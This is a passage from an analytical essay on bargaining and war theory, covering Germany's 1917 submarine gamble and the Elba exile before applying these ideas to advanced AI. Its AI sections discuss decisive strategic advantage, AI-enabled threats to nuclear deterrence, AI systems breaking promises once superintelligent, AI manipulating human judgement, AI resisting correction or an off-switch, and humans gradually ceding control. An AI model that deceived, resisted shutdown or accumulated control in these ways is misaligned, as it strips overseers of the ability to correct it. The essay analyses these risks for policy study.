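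The winning side could prevent the gamble by offering better terms than its military position requires. Whether it does depends on how much of the prize each leader needs to stay in office. Suppose the war is heading for a split of 80 to 20, and the winning leader needs half. If the losing leader needs two thirds, no division keeps both in office. The loser's gamble can bring him two thirds at most 30% of the time, so the winner prefers to risk it. If the losing leader needs only 40%, the winner can offer it and stay in office with the other 60%. Goemans and Fey prove that, when the winning side makes the offer and n is large, the two settle if the outcome matters more to the winner's supporters than to the loser's, and the loser gambles if it matters more to his own supporters.

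A leader's supporters would do better if they could promise to keep him after a bad outcome that wasn't his fault, but once it happens they have no reason to keep their word. This commitment problem arises within one country, whereas when a shift in power causes war, the problem is between two states.

### Germany's submarine campaign

Goemans and Fey apply their model to Germany's decision in January 1917 to let its submarines sink ships without restriction, including those of neutral countries. By the end of 1916, Germany's leaders thought they would lose a long war. They also feared the growing Socialist movement, whose party had become the largest in parliament before the war. They hoped to reward workers' sacrifices with conquered land instead of political reform, and to make the defeated countries pay for the war. A peace without land or payments might end the monarchy. Britain's leaders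 could offer workers political reform, and in 1918 they more than doubled the number of people who could vote.

In December 1916, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, demanded complete restitution, full reparation and guarantees for the future. British leaders knew that Germany would refuse and might respond with unrestricted submarine warfare. On 9 January 1917, Germany's leaders decided to begin the campaign. The day before, Field Marshal Hindenburg had written that they expected war with America. The chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, had long opposed the campaign as an all-or-nothing gamble. When he asked what would happen if the admirals were wrong, they asked what he expected to happen by autumn without the submarines. The United States entered the war in April.

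The German records fit the theory well. They show that leaders understood how badly the plan could end but chose it because they thought the alternative was defeat. But the gamble may also have made sense for Germany itself. If defeat was nearly certain, a leader with no fear of losing office might have taken the same risk. The navy claimed that it could weaken Britain enough to force negotiations before American help arrived, and anyone who believed this would have expected the campaign to improve Germany's prospects on average. Goemans and Fey argue that it made very good and very bad outcomes more likely without improving the average outcome. The leaders' fears show that they saw the danger, but not how likely they thought disaster was.

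Another explanation is that each side doubted the other would keep a peace. Goemans and Fey reply that Germany's new demands were mostly economic, and that it was willing to restore Belgium on certain conditions, even though this would have left Germany less able to resist a future attack. This answer is reasonable for Germany but less convincing for Britain. Lloyd George wanted to destroy Prussian militarism, which suggests he didn't trust any peace that left the German regime intact. British generals also expected to win eventually, so Britain had reason to refuse a compromise even if its leaders weren't worried about their jobs.

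A war can last a long time even when no leader is desperate. Fearon's *Fighting rather than Bargaining* (2007) considers a government that makes offers to a rebel group but can't promise not to lower them later. A weak group that accepts an offer reveals its weakness and can expect worse terms afterwards, so it may keep fighting to look strong. The model concerns civil wars, but any side that wants to hide that it is losing could have the same motive.

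The end of the war also complicates the theory. After the army's offensives of 1918 had failed, Hindenburg and his deputy, Erich Ludendorff, told the Kaiser in late September to seek an armistice, even though the regime was close to collapse. A leader with nothing left to lose also needs followers willing to take the risk with him. A month later, German admirals planned a last attack on the British fleet, but many of their sailors mutinied. Most of those killed would have been sailors, who had much less to gain than their commanders from saving the regime or the navy's honour.

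### Leaving the loser something to keep

If an actor gambles because it has nothing to lose, its opponent can try to give it something to lose. In the bank example, the owners expect 6 from gambling. If the deposit insurer paid them slightly more than that to close immediately, it would lose about 11 in all, including the 5 already missing, compared with 24 on average if they gambled.

More generally, suppose a losing side has a probability p of winning a prize worth W by gambling, and will otherwise lose everything. It does at least as well by conceding if it can then keep something worth

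K ≥ p × W.

If a last attack has a 20% chance of success, the loser needs a guarantee worth 20 to give up a try at a prize of 100, and one worth 200 if the prize is 1,000. If the prize is control of everything both sides care about, the winner has to leave the loser a fifth of it. This may still be a good bargain if the winner would otherwise face a destructive attack. But the leaders in Goemans and Fey's model won't accept a guarantee that keeps their country safe and removes them from office unless they also get something for themselves, such as immunity from prosecution or a comfortable exile.

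Generous treatment can encourage others to get into trouble. If every failing bank's owners received a little over 6, the owners of a solvent bank worth only 5 would do better to let it fail. Downs and Rocke's voters face the same dilemma, because a leader who knows he will be safe after a defeat has less reason to avoid starting a reckless war.

A regulator can partly avoid the problem by acting before a bank's capital is gone, while its owners still have something to lose. A 1991 US law requires this. Ben-David and colleagues found that distressed banks behaved differently after Congress passed it, although they couldn't be sure the law was the cause. No regulator has similar authority over governments at war.

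The guarantee also has to be credible. In 1814, the powers that had defeated Napoleon let him rule the island of Elba and promised him two million francs a year from France. The new French government didn't pay, and less than a year after he arrived, he sailed back to France with about a thousand soldiers and retook power for a hundred days. The broken promise gave him less reason to stay, and the winners had let him keep enough men to make a return possible. Ideally, a guarantee gives the loser something he values highly but can't use to renew the fight.

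Reputation can make such promises more credible if the winner expects to deal with other losers later. In 2003, President Charles Taylor of Liberia resigned and went into exile in Nigeria, which had offered him asylum. Nigeria agreed to hand him over in 2006, and an international court later sentenced him to 50 years in prison for his part in the war in neighbouring Sierra Leone. There were good reasons to put him on trial, but other rulers considering exile may now doubt that it will protect them. A government that wants those rulers to leave peacefully therefore has some reason to keep its promises. A winner who will never need another rival to surrender does not have that reason, so the loser in a decisive encounter may trust only what remains under his own control.

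### Cases that people remember because they ended badly

Suppose 100 leaders are losing wars, and 80 settle while 20 gamble. If 16 of the gambles fail, a historian who studies the worst defeats may find that every leader involved had gambled, even though most losing leaders settled. Successful gambles are also easy to mistake for good judgement.

Goemans and Fey acknowledge that they deliberately chose a case with enormous consequences and that it can't replace a test on many wars. They suggest that the same reasoning may explain Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor, but people also study that case because of how it ended. A more informative test would be to start with every government losing a war at a given time and see what each did next.

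Ben-David and colleagues could do this for banks because banks file regular reports whether or not they are in trouble. But a bank that fails stops reporting, so a study that follows banks for a year could miss some that gambled. The researchers got very similar results when they followed banks for only one quarter, which leaves less time for any to drop out. Wars that threaten to destroy a regime are much rarer, and researchers seldom have records of how leaders privately judged their chances.

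## Whether the transition to advanced AI would contain decisive bargaining moments

Germany's leaders in January 1917 knew they were staking everything on one decision. The development of advanced AI might bring governments, companies or AI systems to a similar point. It might also never do so, or the decisive step might seem routine at the time.

Four tests help distinguish a decisive moment from an ordinary crisis. The stake must be worth more than all the parties' later dealings, since reputation can still protect a smaller stake. The outcome must be irreversible, because a loser who can recover can also retaliate. The parties must be able to tell beforehand when the moment will come. Only a few of them can have the power to contest the outcome, or others could still punish the winner.

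Whether an encounter is decisive depends mostly on the size and permanence of the stakes, and even one that nobody saw coming can be decisive. If the parties can foresee the date, restraint breaks down earlier, by backward induction, but they also have time to make a deal while they still need each other.

### What a decisive strategic advantage would take

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined a decisive strategic advantage as one large enough to achieve complete world domination. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on what everyone else has, so one that could have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be harder than destruction, because it may require being safe from both present and future attacks. *Demonstrating Restraint*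 (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies the idea to states and requires that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes two degrees of military success. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its rivals in most disputes, but nuclear deterrence would still work. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have its rivals at its mercy. Only the monopoly clearly meets the irreversibility test, because a rival with a working nuclear arsenal can still refuse the terms it fears most.

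*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) identifies three conditions for the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage. Its military power would have to rise very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with a gradual rise. The state would also have to defeat nuclear deterrents, and its rivals would have to fail to stop it beforehand.

The case for a sudden rise is that AI systems may speed up AI research, which would make a small lead compound. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive.

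Suppose a rival is always three months behind. If capability doubles every 12 months, the leader stays about 1.2 times as capable as the rival. But suppose the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before:

| Months since the leader started | Leader's capability as a multiple of the rival's |
|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2 |
| 21 | 2.0 |
| 22.5 | 2.8 |
| 23.6 | 8.7 |

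The same three months become far more valuable towards the end. This pattern can't continue for long, because it implies infinite capability after 24 months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also questions whether each improvement would keep making the next one so much easier. It adds that a system able to overwhelm today's AI might not overwhelm a rival's system that was only slightly worse.

Nuclear weapons are the main obstacle to a decisive bargaining moment. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani called nuclear deterrence a key check on technologically superior states. Their interviewer, Rodriguez, explains why even a 95% effective first strike would be an enormous gamble. Against 400 warheads, it would leave 20. The attacker also couldn't test the strike on the real target, so it would have to trust its AI's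 estimate of how well the strike would work.

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI might make the oceans "transparent", exposing submarines, and might locate mobile missile launchers. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, likewise argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national security law, is more doubtful, because American nuclear weapons aren't networked and so can't be hacked directly, and because the sea limits how well engine noise carries, no matter how capable the system listening for it. But the article acknowledges that an attacker might hack the systems that transmit launch orders.

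Slow construction is a weaker obstacle to decisive bargaining moments than it may seem. It gives rivals time while a state builds a new weapon, but the rivals also have to build their defences. Work on the first of America's new Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, according to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025). If AI made it possible to track the submarines in 2028, the navy couldn't redesign them in a few months. An attacker would gain most from slow construction if the attack needed only software, because then only the defender would have to build hardware.

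### The balance of AI power

The United States is the country most likely to lead. Patell and Guest see some chance that it will have powerful AI well before anyone else, because it has several development advantages and a small lead might compound. Katzke and Futerman think that the United States and its allies are uniquely placed to build superintelligence, but that China may be able to compete.

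It is harder to say how far ahead the leader is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them is stronger. Some analysts also expect espionage to erase any lead quickly.

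Rendall and colleagues find that many Americans already describe a race with China, and that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project. But they don't think China appears determined to race to superintelligence yet. If they are right, American leaders could cause the race they fear by acting as though it had already begun.

They want the United States to work on AI safety instead, both alone and with other countries. Regular talks would give each government future meetings to care about, and a way to explain an accident before the other side treated it as an attack. But talks can't restrain a government that expects it will soon no longer need them.

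### A race between states

The stakes in a race for a strategic monopoly would easily be large enough to outweigh future reputational value. The race would also have few contestants, though Russia or another nuclear-armed state could challenge the result, perhaps by siding with the weaker rival. Whether the result would be irreversible depends mostly on nuclear deterrents.

The date might be hard to recognise. In 1949, British and American aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters, but some senior American officials doubted the evidence. According to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an AI breakthrough is unlikely to leave such a trace. But *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the American AI policy institute IAPS, predicts that China will track American projects closely, because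 their security probably isn't good enough to prevent it. Both could be right, since a spy might learn a new system's exact test scores without learning whether it can find submarines.

If a rival sees a monopoly coming, it has to act before the leader finishes. Katzke and Futerman think it might risk a limited attack on data centres, hoping to avoid a wider war. The decisive moment would then be the last date on which such an attack could work, which might be long before superintelligence exists. The two sides could also disagree about when that date is.

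A leader might also choose not to use its advantage. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* gives the example of the United States, which didn't try to conquer the world while it alone had nuclear weapons, and attributes this to ethical and political constraints. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the early American arsenal was small and might not have been enough for conquest.

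### Sharing the future before anyone has won it

Two powers that might each become dominant could agree to share the gains. *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives an example in which the United States and China each control 10 units of resources and have an even chance of dominance. Without an agreement, the winner will control 10,000 units and the loser 1, but they could agree to take 5,000 each.

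Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of its resources, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000. On that assumption, the gamble is worth no more to either power than a guaranteed 100 units, and the deal gives each of them 50 times that. Both prefer an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92% chance of winning. They have to make the deal before the winner is known, because after that there is no risk left to insure against.

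The deal depends heavily on that assumption. If each extra unit were worth as much as the last, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, slightly more than the deal. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's argument that people are wary of staking everything they have on an even chance of doubling it, but that an AI system may not be held back by this caution. Two governments might therefore accept a deal that AI systems acting for themselves would refuse.

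Suppose they sign it and one side then pulls ahead. Breaking the deal would bring that side another 5,000 units, and a rival that can no longer hurt it can't punish it. Yet by the same assumption, going from 5,000 units to 10,000 is worth no more than going from 10 to 20. If a failed attempt would leave it with 1 unit, it should keep the deal unless it is at least 92% sure of success. A few rival submarines that it can't find might therefore do more to make it keep the deal than concern for its reputation. If it has a true decisive strategic advantage, though, it would be sure of success.

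Patell and Guest argue that promises alone would reassure nobody in that case, because voters may not punish a leader for breaking his word to an adversary, especially if their country gains from it, and other countries may have few threats left to make. Making sacrifices beforehand to signal good intentions doesn't help much either. A state that wanted to dominate would willingly make them, because it has even more to gain than a peaceful state from avoiding an attack while it builds its lead. A ruler might still prefer being admired to being hated, but Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough.

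One proposal is for a state to place assets in escrow and lose them if it breaks its promise. In Forethought's example, those assets would have to be worth more than 5,000 units to the state, and it is hard to see where anyone could keep them out of the state's reach.

Forethought considers several ways to enforce the deal:

- **Growing in step.** Each side retaliates against small breaches, so that neither gets far ahead. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty worked partly in this way, by limiting defences so that both superpowers stayed vulnerable. It fails if one side can build the decisive technology in secret.
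- **Short agreements.** The two sides settle only the next 20 years, say, and then renegotiate. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years. But whoever is stronger at the renewal will get better terms, so both may race to be in that position.
- **Automatic penalties.** Each side gives AI systems the power to punish a breach, even one by its own government. The other side has to verify that they would really do so.
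- **A joint enforcer.** The two sides build an AI-controlled force that is strong enough to deter either of them.

A joint enforcer is the only one of these that would still be useful after one side had clearly overtaken the other, and it would have to stay stronger than the leader. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* describes a milder version, an arbitrator that only checks whether the parties mean what they promise. Even this arbitrator would need far more computing power than any of the parties, and its computing power would have to grow with theirs. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not. Both governments would also have to hand over real power while they still had the most to lose by doing so.

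### A war between AI systems and people

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon and Powell's theory of war to AI systems that are about as powerful as humanity and whose goals conflict with ours. The paper leaves out much stronger systems because the theory applies no better to them than to people who step on anthills.

Suppose a war between people and AI systems would destroy a fifth of what they are fighting over. If the two sides agree about the odds of winning, that loss leaves room for a peaceful division, as it does between states. But if people think they have a 70% chance of winning and the AI systems think they have a 60% chance, people will want at least 56% of the total and the AI systems at least 48%, so no division can satisfy both.

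Goldstein thinks such disagreements are especially likely here, because tests of AI are little help in predicting who would win a war and there have been no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Some people may refuse to believe that AI systems could fight at all, and so see no need to bargain.

Even if the two sides agreed about the odds, AI systems would keep getting stronger, and that shift in power could lead to war, as it can between states. Some of the things they would bargain over, such as whether AI systems may improve themselves or whether people may switch them off, would also shift power. Giving up an off-switch comes closest to passing the four tests. People could lose everything, they might never get the switch back, and someone would have to remove it at a particular time. The fourth test, that there are only a few contestants, is less clearly met because different AI systems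 might not act together.

A war might also be harder to limit. In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one side limits itself, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3, so each side should hold back only if it is more than 50% sure that the other will. Human armies can reach that confidence through obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between soldiers and civilians. AI systems may have no cities or civilians that people could spare in return for the AI systems sparing human ones.

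Goldstein's remedies include slower growth in AI capabilities, better ways to measure them, and property rights that would let AI systems trade with people. He also suggests giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions, or even a territory such as Antarctica. Trade and rights make peace more valuable as long as each side needs the other. They offer less protection against a system that could soon do everything people do for it, so they work best alongside limits on capability growth.

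### Would an AI keep a promise it no longer needed to keep?

*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a more one-sided hypothetical bargain. A young AI that people could still shut down offers to spend a good share of the universe's resources on a wonderful future for humanity if people let it become superintelligent.

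They think people should refuse. Humans evolved a sense of honour because keeping promises was usually useful and because a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than a precise sense of when cheating would help. Training an AI is a different process and probably wouldn't produce the same feeling. A superintelligence would also have no practical reason to keep its word, since nobody could punish it.

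Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with European powers that signed treaties with Native Americans and broke them once the tribes could no longer resist. The Europeans saw this as the last round of the game. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that some European governments mostly kept their treaties, and that many rulers in history generously rewarded foreign supporters. Their examples therefore show that such betrayals happen, but not how often.

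Even an honest AI might be unable to make the deal. Suppose a reckless company is two months from building a system that would destroy both humanity and the young AI. Humanity and the AI would both gain from an agreement, but people can't tell a sincere promise from a false or mistaken one. The AI could offer them tools for checking, but they would have to trust the tools. Two superintelligences might find it easier to reach an agreement, because each could examine how the other makes decisions, much as the cooperating programs described earlier read each other's code.

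One reply is that people might not need to judge an AI's trustworthiness very accurately. By the earlier formula for the driver in the desert, an AI that would have to give up only 1% of its gains does better by being trustworthy if people judge it correctly at least 50.3% of the time, because even a slightly better chance of release outweighs such a small sacrifice. But people would have to act on their judgement, and a laboratory afraid of a competitor might release an AI it distrusts. A clever AI could also learn what convinces people, which could push their accuracy back to 50% or below.

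Present systems offer some grounds for hope, since Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in more than half of its last rounds in Affonso's tests. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, but doubt that such an AI can bind the superintelligence it becomes. They point out that most adults don't feel bound by promises they made at age four.

Their practical argument is stronger than their claim about honour, which depends on what future training will produce. It counts mainly against deals in which people give up control first and receive everything later. Smaller deals with weaker systems, in which each side can check what it receives and stop if unhappy, don't require anybody to trust a superintelligence.

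### Choosing the goals of a successor

If AI systems help to build their successors, the choice of a successor's goals could settle more than any negotiation with the successor. The developer would know roughly when it had to choose. Very few people or systems might take part, and outsiders might learn of the choice only afterwards.

It is less clear whether the choice would be irreversible. Developers can retrain or replace a system that turns out badly, so one mistake needn't be decisive. That changes if the successor can resist correction, or if it designs the next system before anyone notices the mistake.

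Patell and Guest consider a chain of guarantees, in which each AI system refuses to help build a successor unless the successor will accept the same limits. If the limits have a 99% chance of surviving each step, they have an 82% chance of surviving 20 steps but only a 37% chance of surviving 100. A more reliable chain could make badly chosen goals as permanent as good ones. Early choices could also rule out later bargaining tools, such as safe Pareto improvements.

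### Dividing resources in space

The resources of other stars would far exceed everything people have bargained over so far. Forethought considers several ways of allocating them, including auctions and equal shares for every citizen. An auction would take place on a publicly known date. Radio spectrum auctions are a small precedent. People treated the first serious proposal for one as a joke, but the first American auction raised more than $600 million and later ones raised tens of billions.

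Governments enforce spectrum licences, but there may be nobody to enforce an auction of stars against a power that can reach a star first. If one power already dominates, the allocation will only confirm its position. If several powers of roughly equal strength are dividing the stars, the bargaining could be decisive, but they would also be able to defend their shares. Forethought's suggestion that early deals might cover only part of anyone's future resources, perhaps a tenth, would help most in that case, because it would leave them something to bargain with later.

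### Losing control without a decisive moment

Control could also shift through many small bargains. People might let an AI system approve small payments, then larger ones, then manage a department, because it did well at each step. This requires no broken promises, so the system's good reputation offers no protection against the shift and may even speed it up.

Something similar has happened between people. The East India Company gained power in India partly through deals with local factions. It helped Mir Jafar, who commanded Bengal's forces, become Bengal's ruler, and before long the company effectively ruled Bengal itself. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people needed money and sold theirs almost immediately for very little. No single sale mattered much, but a small group of insiders ended up with enormous wealth.

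Small bargains at least give people chances to stop, as instalments do in other exchanges. If people give up 1% of their remaining influence in each bargain, they will have lost half of their original influence after 69 bargains and nine tenths after about 230. At one bargain a month, losing nine tenths would take about 19 years.

AI systems might bargain much faster. Mazarr (2026), in *AI as Strategist*, had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. He calls the results anecdotal but thinks they suggest a world where AI agents trade dozens of moves a day and human leaders can hardly follow. At 24 bargains a day, 230 bargains would take less than ten days. A government that reviewed its position once a month could lose most of its influence between reviews.
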